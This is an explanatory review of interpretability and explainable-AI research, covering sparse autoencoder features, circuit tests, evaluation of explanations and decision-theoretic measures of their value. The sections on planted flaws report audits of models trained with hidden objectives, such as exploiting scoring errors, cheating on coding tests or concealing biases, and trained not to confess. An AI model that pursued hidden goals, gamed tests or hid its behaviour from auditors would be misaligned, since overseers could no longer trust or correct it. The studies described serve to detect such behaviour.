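At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because the network seems to represent more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding from few features, so the features need not mean anything to people. A person or a language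 model labels each feature afterward by looking at the passages where it is most active and naming what they share.

A circuit is a set of features or other components and the links through which they affect each other and the output. In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The diagram was only a hypothesis until they tested it by suppressing that feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

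The diagram came from a substitute model, built to imitate the original but with parts that people can inspect, so it may describe only the substitute. The change of answer is better evidence about the original model because it happened there. However, this kind of work takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt.

### Predicting when a feature is active

A label such as "legal text" implies which passages will activate the feature. Suppose the feature is active on 100 passages in a test set, and 90 of them are legal. Its precision as a detector of legal text is 90 percent, and someone who reads only those 100 passages will think the label is right. But the test set holds 1,000 legal passages, so the feature's recall is only 9 percent. The label leads people to expect activity on 910 legal passages where there is none.

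A common way of scoring labels would miss this. Suppose the test set has 100,000 passages, and researchers ask a judge to sort the 100 active passages from 100 inactive ones picked at random. Only about one of the inactive ones will be legal. A judge who calls every legal passage active will be right about 90 active passages and 99 inactive ones, for a score of 94.5 percent. To expose the problem, the researchers must include legal passages on which the feature is inactive.

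They might then find that the feature responds to liability clauses in contracts. If the test set has 95 such clauses and the feature is active on 86 of them, the new label has a precision of 86 percent and a recall of 91 percent. It scores slightly lower than the old label on the measure where the old label did well, but it is far better overall.

Even a label with high precision and recall may name something that only occurs alongside what the feature responds to. If every liability clause in the test set contains the word "indemnify", a feature labelled "liability clause" may be responding to that word. Researchers at OpenAI acknowledged this weakness when they automated the labelling of individual units in the language model GPT-2. Such a label may fail when the data change.

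### Changing the feature

If the feature makes the model write about liability, suppressing it should remove that content from a draft contract, and amplifying the feature should add it where it does not belong. The test is strongest when researchers state the expected change beforehand, as in the "Sacramento" example.

Circuits need further checks, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out. A circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. It should be complete, meaning that the circuit and the whole model still behave alike when researchers disable the same parts in both. It should also be minimal, with no part that the task doesn't need. These demands conflict, so a circuit cannot always meet all three.

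In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They scored each description by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. Šekrst and Geld object that this checks whether the text identifies the activation, not whether it explains it. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The list may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about the model's choice could be false without lowering the score.

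Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. At the end of a line of verse, a description indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, computed how this changed the activation rebuilt from it, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The next line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal link between the state and the output, but they caution against calling the state a belief or a plan, because an instruction or a tendency towards a certain output would respond to the intervention in the same way.

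### Randomising the weights

Another check tests whether an explanation depends on anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed it for heat maps. Researchers replace a trained network's weights, the numbers it learned, with random ones and compare the maps before and after. For example, if a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output's sensitivity to the two inputs is w₁ and w₂, so an explanation based on sensitivity must change when the weights do. A heat map that hardly changes with new weights cannot help anyone find faults in what the model learned.

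*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's results depend on the data. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these images, two methods called plain and guided backpropagation both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled the features, then used the labels to judge which words had activated them. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers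 fed the model random noise in place of each word.

Features in the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to the word "plaintiff" could therefore be labelled "legal text" and score highly in a network that has learned nothing about law. A high score is evidence of learning only if it clearly exceeds the score for a random copy.

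### The explanatory-virtues framework

Researchers also need a way to choose between explanations that all pass some tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies of the same task that proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. In a framework published through the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they list "virtues" that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from four perspectives in the philosophy of science.

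| Perspective | What it values | "Legal text" as a description of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Makes the observed data probable, makes narrow predictions, and fits background knowledge | Makes the 910 inactive legal passages very improbable |
| Kuhnian (after Thomas Kuhn) | Consistent, simple, broad in scope, and successful on new data | Consistent and simple, but would fail on most new legal passages |
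| Deutschian (after David Deutsch) | Testable, and hard to alter without making it worse | Testable, but easy to improve |
| Nomological | Appeals to general laws | Appeals to none |

The Bayesian perspective also shows why a vaguer label would not help. "Active on some legal text" fits all the data but rules out very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the narrowness of an explanation's predictions its precision, which is unrelated to the 90 percent above. Their scoring guide includes precision and recall in the ordinary sense under accuracy, so anyone who follows it would find the 9 percent.

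David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary has been written as a formula. An explanation's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus the explanation's complexity, and the explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises that score. The label "legal text" fails this test because changing it to "liability clauses in contracts" adds only a few words and removes most of the errors. One could instead keep "legal text" and add exceptions for statutes, judgments and wills, but each exception would make the explanation more complex.

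The framework first requires a mechanistic explanation to identify a chain of causes inside the model, and only then compares virtues. Neither label meets this requirement, which goes beyond precision and recall, because both describe when the feature is active and not what it does. However, the framework does not specify how much of each virtue is enough, and its ratings of whole methods as good, moderate or poor rely on judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current work on features and circuits neglects general laws and explanations that cover many behaviours at once. They suggest that labelling thousands of features may be like naming beetles without learning how they evolved.

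### Searching for planted flaws

An explanation of a model's internals should help someone discover something about the model. To test this, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Questioning can also reveal much about a model. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models.

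*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour, and one right guess counted as a success.

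The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts for the tested model to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 46.9 percent with internal tools and 40.2 percent with chat alone. On models that had learned from example conversations, it was about 34 percent either way. On models with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate.

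Some internal tools did reveal useful clues. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with sparse autoencoder features, but 15 with an improved questioning tool. In another case, the model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore fail because its user cannot turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

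Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. To control what questioning could reveal, they taught some models to explain their true rule and others to cite a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and predicted the rest.

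| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely | Models not trained to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuits | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |

A truthful explanation helped most, and a false one slightly misled the agent. Relevance patching helped in every group. It needs access to the model's internals, but it produces a feature attribution for the ten facts. Features and circuits did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that features and similar readings mostly reflected which facts the model had read, not which ones it had used.

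These results may partly depend on how the researchers planted the rules. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models by another method because the original training had damaged their ability to converse. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more one of the internal tools tended to reveal about its rule.

Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models, towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI agent audited 163 of these models, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three internal tools improved the scores for the racial bias. For the age bias, a tool that pushed the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the scores by 0.21. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the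 bias.

The newest work tests natural language autoencoders. According to Šekrst and Geld, an agent using one traced the hidden objective in Marks's model without access to the training data, which auditors using sparse autoencoders had not managed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested whether the method could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, detect that a hint had misled the model, and catch the model inventing something. Changes to the method, such as reading several layers at once, improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance on every test rose early in training, but longer training made some results worse.

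### From planted flaws to ordinary behaviour

A planted flaw may be easier to see inside a model than an ordinary one. If developers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, that word may show up in its activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) therefore studies mistakes and oddities that nobody planted. In one test, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

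Another AI model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's text stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

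This is strong evidence against relying on these tools for everyday explanations, but it covers only behaviour that can be changed by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the model's internals, because that would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. They note that developers most want internal evidence for questions they cannot settle by editing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

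### Does a decision-maker need to see inside?

Showing a doctor evidence from inside the model might alert her to a cause of its prediction that she would not have suspected. In one of Wang and colleagues' medical models, a reading of the internals showed the word "Asian" alongside "minimal" and "minimizing". A doctor who saw these words beside a recommendation for a low dose would have good reason to question the recommendation.

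She would also have to recognise those words as a warning among many irrelevant ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often failed at that kind of task. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Outputs in plain English are easier to read, but people also believe them more readily. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators will treat such text as testimony, or take the fact that it doesn't mention a fault as proof that there is none. A doctor has even less time than a regulator to check the text.

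She can also test more directly whether a patient's race lowered the recommended dose, by having the software run the record again without it. The hard part is thinking of race as a possible cause, but internal tools may not be much better at suggesting causes than an informed guess. Karvonen and colleagues examined four causes, including the faulty translations, that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural language autoencoders. A language model could guess each of them from a description of the behaviour alone.

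Unlike the doctor, a developer or auditor can spend days on one model, test a suspicion by changing its internals, and look for faults that no single patient's record would reveal. The doctor needs their conclusion in a form she can use, such as a warning that the model relies on a mark from one scanner and is unreliable on scans from other machines. That warning gives her insight into the model's internals even if she never sees a feature or a circuit. If her hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data, the hospital becomes a developer too, and someone there has to repeat the investigation.

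## How much an explanation is worth to a decision

A warning that a model is unreliable on scans from other machines helps a doctor's patients only if it changes what she does. If she would order the same biopsies without it, she has learned something about the model, but the warning has no value for this decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it can improve, or does improve, the results of a specified decision. This gives "useful" an exact meaning in the definition of insight, but doesn't define "true".

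### The value of information

The calculation starts from four things. The state is the fact the decision-maker does not know, such as whether the patient has the disease. The actions are the available choices, such as ordering a biopsy or not. The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. The signal is everything the decision-maker sees before acting, which may include the patient's features (the scan and the record), the model's prediction and an explanation. Researchers also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state.

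In Guo and colleagues' example, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it does not. Ordering no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, because nobody finds out. If 40 percent of patients have the disease, a doctor who knows only this rate would average 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so her best average score is 0.5.

Suppose the features divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease risks of 70 and 10 percent. The best policy is to order biopsies for everyone in the first group, for an average score of 0.7, and for nobody in the second, for an average score of 0.5. The overall score is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6. The value of the information in the features is the improvement, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

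If the groups had risks of 45 and 35 percent instead, the best action would be no biopsy for either, and the value would be zero. The doctor would still learn something about the disease from the features, but it wouldn't change the decision.

The method is the same with more than two groups. For each possible signal, we take the action with the highest expected utility. We then average the results over all signals and subtract the best score possible without a signal.

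### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues consider a reasoner who knows exactly how common the disease is among patients with any given features and prediction, and who always chooses the best action. They prove that an explanation computed only from the features and the prediction cannot improve this reasoner's score.

The software computes the explanation from a patient's features and the prediction, so patients who share both get the same explanation. It therefore can't help the reasoner distinguish the sicker patients in that group from the healthier ones. The reasoner's estimate of their risk stays the same, and so do the best action and the average score. This is true of every such group, so the explanation adds nothing overall. Guo and colleagues derive this from David Blackwell's 1953 theorem that processing a signal can lose information about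 the state but never add any.

The theorem covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases. LIME randomly alters copies of the patient's data, but this doesn't help because the randomness is unrelated to the disease. The argument also applies to the prediction, since a reasoner who has all the data the model had doesn't need the model.

An explanation can still add information if the doctor cannot see some of the model's inputs, such as a laboratory result missing from her screen. It can also add information when the unknown state is a fact about the model. The hospital's models A and B gave the same answers for different reasons, so an auditor could tell which one was running from its internals but not from the features and the predictions.

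In the ordinary case, though, an explanation can help only people who do not fully use what they see. Guo and colleagues say that offering one "assumes irrationality", though a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may simply lack the time to use all the information. They describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation might help. One perceives the features imperfectly and may, for example, miss a lump's jagged outline until a heat map highlights it. The other judges the risk correctly but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation may help this person recognise when the prediction is right and follow it.

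Someone who has no idea how the features relate to the disease cannot benefit in either way, because they have nothing to compare the explanation with. That person needs direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such probabilities as explanations.

### Three values of an explanation

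Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The theoretic value is the best possible gain from using all the information in the features. The human-complementary value is the part of that information not already contained in people's own decisions. The behavioural value is the measured effect of showing people the explanation.

To see how they differ, take 1,000 patients from the example above, 500 in each risk group. With the prediction but no explanation, a doctor orders biopsies for 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. She finds disease in 280 + 10 = 290 of them and scores 0.5 for each of the 500 patients she doesn't biopsy, so her average score is 0.54. With an explanation, she orders biopsies for 450 high-risk and 50 low-risk patients, finds disease in 320 and averages 0.57.

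| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Best score with the features − best score without information | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | Best score with the features − best score from knowing only the doctor's decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | Doctor's score with the explanation − her score without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

The explanation helped this doctor half as much as was possible. Without the other two values, a researcher would not know whether 0.03 was a lot or a little.

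The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can find out whether any explanation could help with a task before they design one. Researchers would then collect people's unaided decisions to calculate the human-complementary value, and run an experiment only if both values were large enough.

The human-complementary value is based on how well an ideal reasoner could do using the doctor's decisions, which may be better than she does herself. If she ordered biopsies for exactly the low-risk half, she would average 0.30, but anyone who reversed her decisions would average 0.60. Her decisions would already contain all the information in the features, so the human-complementary value would be zero, even though she could do better by using that information correctly.

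The behavioural value can be negative or exceed the theoretic value. A doctor who orders biopsies for everyone averages 0.40. If an explanation raises her score to 0.57, the gain is 0.17, which is more than the value of the features. But telling her that only four patients in ten have the disease could have raised her score to 0.50. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

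Doctors may also have information that the model lacks, for instance that a patient looks short of breath. Guo and colleagues check for such information by testing whether adding people's decisions to the model's inputs raises the ideal reasoner's score. If it does, they use the higher score as the limit.

### Heart disease in hospital records

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy scores to MIMIC, a freely accessible collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction, so the biopsy stood in for some further procedure. They inferred the state from two blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score without information. They took this to mean that explanations could help.

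Because every X-ray is different, the researchers sorted similar patients into groups, as in the 2024 work on reliance, and gave the reasoner only each group's disease rate. They chose groups for which the score on new patients was within 0.01 of the score on the patients used to calculate the rates. So 0.12 is the value of knowing a patient's group, and the complete X-ray may be worth more.

They then asked how much an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation without seeing the X-ray. Similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but all the explanations were far less informative than the features, so a doctor would still have to get most of what she needed from the X-ray.

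The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would imply that doctors' decisions contained almost none of the useful information. But the data did not include doctors' decisions, so the researchers inferred them by applying a rule to eight kinds of finding in radiologists' reports. The radiologists were describing images, not deciding who needed a procedure, so the calculation may understate what they knew. The researchers did not measure whether any of the explanations helped doctors.

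### Fake reviews and random heat maps

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment to measure real effects. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fakes that other online workers had been paid to write. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The AI, a simple model that weighed the words in a review, was right 87 percent of the time, while people without help did no better than chance.

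Some participants saw the model's prediction with a heat map of the ten words with the most weight. Others saw the prediction with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, or with a heat map that coloured words at random. The last column gives the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues calculated, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Behavioural value |
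|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 61.9% | – |
| Prediction and heat map | 72.5% | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Prediction and random heat map | about 69% | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy | 74.6% | – |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to how much room people had to improve, since their decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews. But the random heat map, a placebo that gives a person who has the review no information about the model or the hotel, produced about two-thirds of the real heat map's gain.

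The likely reason is that any heat map made people follow the model more often, and the model was much better than they were. People agreed with the model 78.7 percent of the time when they saw the real heat map and 73.4 percent of the time when they saw the random one. Someone who agreed 78.7 percent of the time, regardless of whether the model was right, would be correct in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71 percent of cases. The same calculation for the random heat map gives 67 percent. The actual scores were only about two points higher, so participants' ability to tell good advice from bad added little. The difference in agreement is also large enough to explain the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups.

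People agreed with the model's predictions more often when shown the real heat map, which Lai and Tan take as evidence that they had learned something from it beyond "the placebo effect". Agreement alone cannot show that they had. People in all five groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group given the model's accuracy and the group shown the random heat map.

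A further test by Lai and Tan supports the simpler explanation. They falsely told some participants that the model was only 50 percent accurate. These participants still did better than those who heard nothing about its accuracy, although the statement should have made them ignore the model. The advantage disappeared when the message added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

A positive behavioural value does not show that an explanation gave people insight or calibrated their trust. In this experiment, each extra percentage point of agreement with the model raised accuracy by about 0.74 points. With a model that was right half the time, it would have made no difference to accuracy, and with one that was right 40 percent of the time, it would have lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The effect of a real explanation beyond that of a placebo is more informative. People could have done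 better than any of the groups in the experiment by always following the model, as Guo and colleagues noted in their 2024 reanalysis of the same data.

### Sentiment and the audit for toxic training

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed the experiments in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw highlights of words supporting the model's answer, highlights of words supporting each possible answer, a mixture of the two approaches, or highlights chosen by experts. The behavioural values ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The only clear effect was that highlighting words for both answers lowered accuracy on beer reviews by 0.02.

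According to Guo and colleagues, researchers who had applied the framework beforehand would have expected this failure. With one exception, the highlights contained almost no information about a review's sentiment that people's own decisions lacked. However, Guo and colleagues already knew the results when they made this claim. They also hold that an explanation with little information of its own may help people get more out of the text, so a low figure for the highlights alone does not rule out a benefit. Such a calculation would be more convincing if researchers published it before an experiment and the result then agreed with it.

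In their last application, an audit, they trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges. It was given a text, a continuation by one of the two trained models and, in some conditions, up to five internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description. It had to classify whether the model that wrote the continuation had been trained on toxic comments.

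| Internal features shown | Gain in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

An ideal reasoner could get nearly all the useful information from three features, and the fourth and fifth added almost nothing. The judge kept improving with more features but stayed well below the ideal score. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge was not using all the available information and that training might help. For a human auditor, that training would mean practice in reading the features rather than being given more of them.

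The gain of 0.04 is weak evidence of how much people would benefit. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the features, so they may have suited it better than they would suit a human reader. In addition, only the prompts with features instructed it to act as a security analyst. That difference probably mattered little, because a single feature with the same instructions brought no improvement.

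### Showing people what they have missed

If researchers can calculate what information people's decisions lack, they can design explanations to supply it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, first looked for missing information in data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were real or AI-generated. People's own decisions contained about 15 percent of the available information and the model's predictions about 65 percent. Decisions that people made with the model's help contained only about 30 percent, so people had ignored much of the information it offered. Knowing whether a face flickered, for example, could have improved people's own decisions more than the model's predictions.

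The researchers then adapted SHAP, which usually divides the prediction among the features, so that its scores divide the value that the prediction adds to people's own judgement. To calculate these scores, the researchers first need to collect decisions that people make without the AI's help.

In a test of the method, 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the features had meaningless names and altered scales, so people could not interpret them. One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood, but the models were about equally accurate. Some participants saw ordinary SHAP scores, some saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features where the model could add the most, and some saw no explanation.

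With the six-feature model, the highlights reduced people's average error by 6.94 percentage points from their first guesses. Ordinary SHAP scores reduced it by 5.88 points and the prediction alone by 5.96, so the scores added nothing to the prediction. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights improved by only 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across the three conditions. The highlights helped only when the model had information that people lacked.

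The experiment shows that the method can work, but the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. In a hospital, they would first have to find out what the doctors didn't know, and the doctors might have information that the model lacked.

### When people disagree about utilities

The utilities in the biopsy example treat a needless biopsy and a missed disease as equally bad, since each scores 0.5 less than the right choice. Many doctors would disagree, and some would judge a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. If a doctor thinks a biopsy is worthwhile at any risk above 20 percent, the score for no biopsy should be 0.2 instead of 0.5.

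This can change which explanation is better. Suppose explanation A, shown without the features, divides patients into two halves with disease risks of 70 and 10 percent. Explanation B identifies a fifth of patients as certain to have the disease and leaves the rest with a risk of 25 percent.

| Risk above which a biopsy is worthwhile | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
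| 80% | 0 | 0.04 |

Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value of each explanation at every possible threshold. If one explanation is at least as good as the other at every threshold, it is more informative whatever the utilities are. Neither explanation meets that condition here, so someone has to decide how bad it is to miss a disease before choosing between them.

They also propose using an explanation's lowest value across all thresholds, but this is zero for both A and B. At a threshold of 5 percent, for example, the doctor would order a biopsy for everyone whatever the explanation. It is more useful to compare explanations over the range of thresholds that doctors find reasonable.

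Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, adds that anyone who calls a decision good or bad is assuming some utility, even if they don't write it down. She accepts that researchers should not use decision theory where they cannot define a correct outcome, but says they should not be evaluating decisions in those cases either. Her position is consistent, but it leaves out many uses of language models, such as drafting a treatment plan when several plans would be acceptable.

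### The unrealistic reasoner

Another objection is that nobody knows the true probabilities or always chooses the best action. Hullman replies that the ideal reasoner is a benchmark, not a description of people. Researchers don't know how limited each person's knowledge and attention are, so they calculate an upper limit on performance and measure how far people fall short of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also defines a signal's value by its best possible use, while acknowledging that people may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight.

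The reply works better for low values than for high ones. Explaining the features has little point if even an ideal reasoner would gain almost nothing from them. But people may be unable to gain much from the features even when an ideal reasoner would, however good the explanation is.

The limit also holds only if people and the reasoner have the same information. In the reanalyses, the reasoner knew only which group a review belonged to, while participants had read the whole text and could in principle have beaten the limit. Guo and colleagues warn that studies should show participants the grouped information too, but it is hard to see how a study could do that with a review or an X-ray.

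### Explanations that serve another purpose

Some explanations serve purposes other than improving the decision. A rejected applicant may deserve reasons even if they change nothing. One reader of Hullman's first article pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a model that gives no reasons, however accurate it is. Explanations could then benefit patients by persuading radiologists to use the model. An experiment that requires everyone to use the model would not measure this benefit.

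Another reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students would enrol out of indignation, and a researcher who measured only regret would conclude that the explanation had made their decisions worse. But those students learned something that mattered to them and that the utility did not include.

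Hullman agreed that a complete theory should account for explanations that reveal that a problem is badly specified. She doubted that this excused most of the field, because researchers also struggle to state clear goals for tasks that suit optimisation.

### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that this assumes an explanation must directly reveal the fact the decision depends on, such as the patient's condition. Telling a doctor that the model is right 60 percent of the time doesn't help her verify a diagnosis, because the figure is the same for every patient. It could still improve her decisions by leading her to rely more on what she knows about the patient. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring how much information an explanation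 contains by itself, and then testing whether the explanations that contain the most help the most.

Their evidence does not refute Fok and Weld's claim, which was about people and AI together outperforming either alone. Heat maps raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews without verifying anything, but only to 72.5 percent, far below the model's 87 percent. The highlights in the house-price experiment also reduced people's errors without verifying any prices, but the researchers compared those errors with the errors in people's first guesses, not with the model's error.

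The two accounts are also more similar than the objection implies. Fok and Weld's clearest example of a verifiable explanation is a highlighted route through a maze, but an ideal reasoner who could see the maze would learn nothing from it. The route helps people because following it is easier than finding it. Guo and colleagues say explanations give this kind of help to people who cannot use everything they see.

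## What more ethical decisions would mean

An explanation can improve decisions on average while making them worse for one group. If half of a doctor's patients are women, her average score could rise by 0.03 even though it rose by 0.08 for men and fell by 0.02 for women. The ethical criterion is whether an explanation makes decisions depend less on protected attributes where those attributes should not matter, which the average does not show. Sex can matter to a diagnosis but should not matter to a loan, so a loan officer who sees a model's advice on each application is a clearer example than a doctor.

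### Errors of judgement and unequal treatment

The word "bias" covers both errors of judgement and unequal treatment. Several errors of judgement can arise when people use AI advice:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence.
- Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates. An officer who sees a low score before she reads the file may rate the applicant lower than she otherwise would.
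- Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's beliefs, or to interpret evidence so that it fits.
- Base-rate neglect is the failure to consider how common something is. Suppose 5 in 100 borrowers default, and a warning sign appears in the files of 80 percent of those who default and 20 percent of those who repay. The sign then appears for 4 defaulters and 19 others, so a borrower with the sign has a 17 percent chance of defaulting. An officer who neglects the base rate might think the chance is 80 percent.

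These errors can affect every applicant alike, and correcting them can make treatment less equal. Suppose a bank's model treats foreign and local applicants the same, and an officer who is prejudiced against foreigners accepts whatever it recommends. If explanations encourage her to judge each case herself, her automation bias shrinks, but her prejudice begins to affect decisions. Making treatment more equal can also increase errors. An officer who rejects foreigners whenever she sees the warning sign, but judges locals more carefully, could end the unequal treatment by rejecting everyone with the sign.

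It also matters whether the bias is in the model or in the person. Suppose a model underestimates women's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, and a loan officer who favours women adds the 10 points back. Together they treat women and men equally. If engineers correct only the model, the officer's favouritism puts men at a disadvantage. If training removes only the officer's bias, the model's bias puts women at a disadvantage.

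### Noticing unfairness, feeling fairness and deciding fairly

Studies of explanations and fairness can measure whether people notice that a model is unfair, whether they feel that a decision is fair, or whether their own decisions become fairer. These effects can occur separately. An officer may notice that the model gives foreigners lower scores but approve the same people as before, because she cannot tell which applicants it treated unfairly. An explanation that mentions only income and debts may convince her that the model is fair when it also uses nationality. An explanation that draws her attention to income may lead her to treat foreigners more fairly even if she doesn't suspect that the model is unfair.

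People's sense of fairness also depends on what they think caused a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues described a cancer prediction system to 85 people recruited through university mailing lists, student dormitories and online data science groups. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was 88 percent accurate, and a model trained only on patients of "Race B", with a third as much data, was 78 percent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems. One was 88 percent accurate for both races, another was 83 percent accurate for both, and the third kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

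Participants preferred a system with equal accuracy for both races when the separate models were equally accurate or when they knew nothing about the models' accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference. Anyone who rated 88 percent accuracy for Race A and 78 percent for Race B as fairer than 88 percent for both preferred a system that was worse for Race B and no better for Race A.

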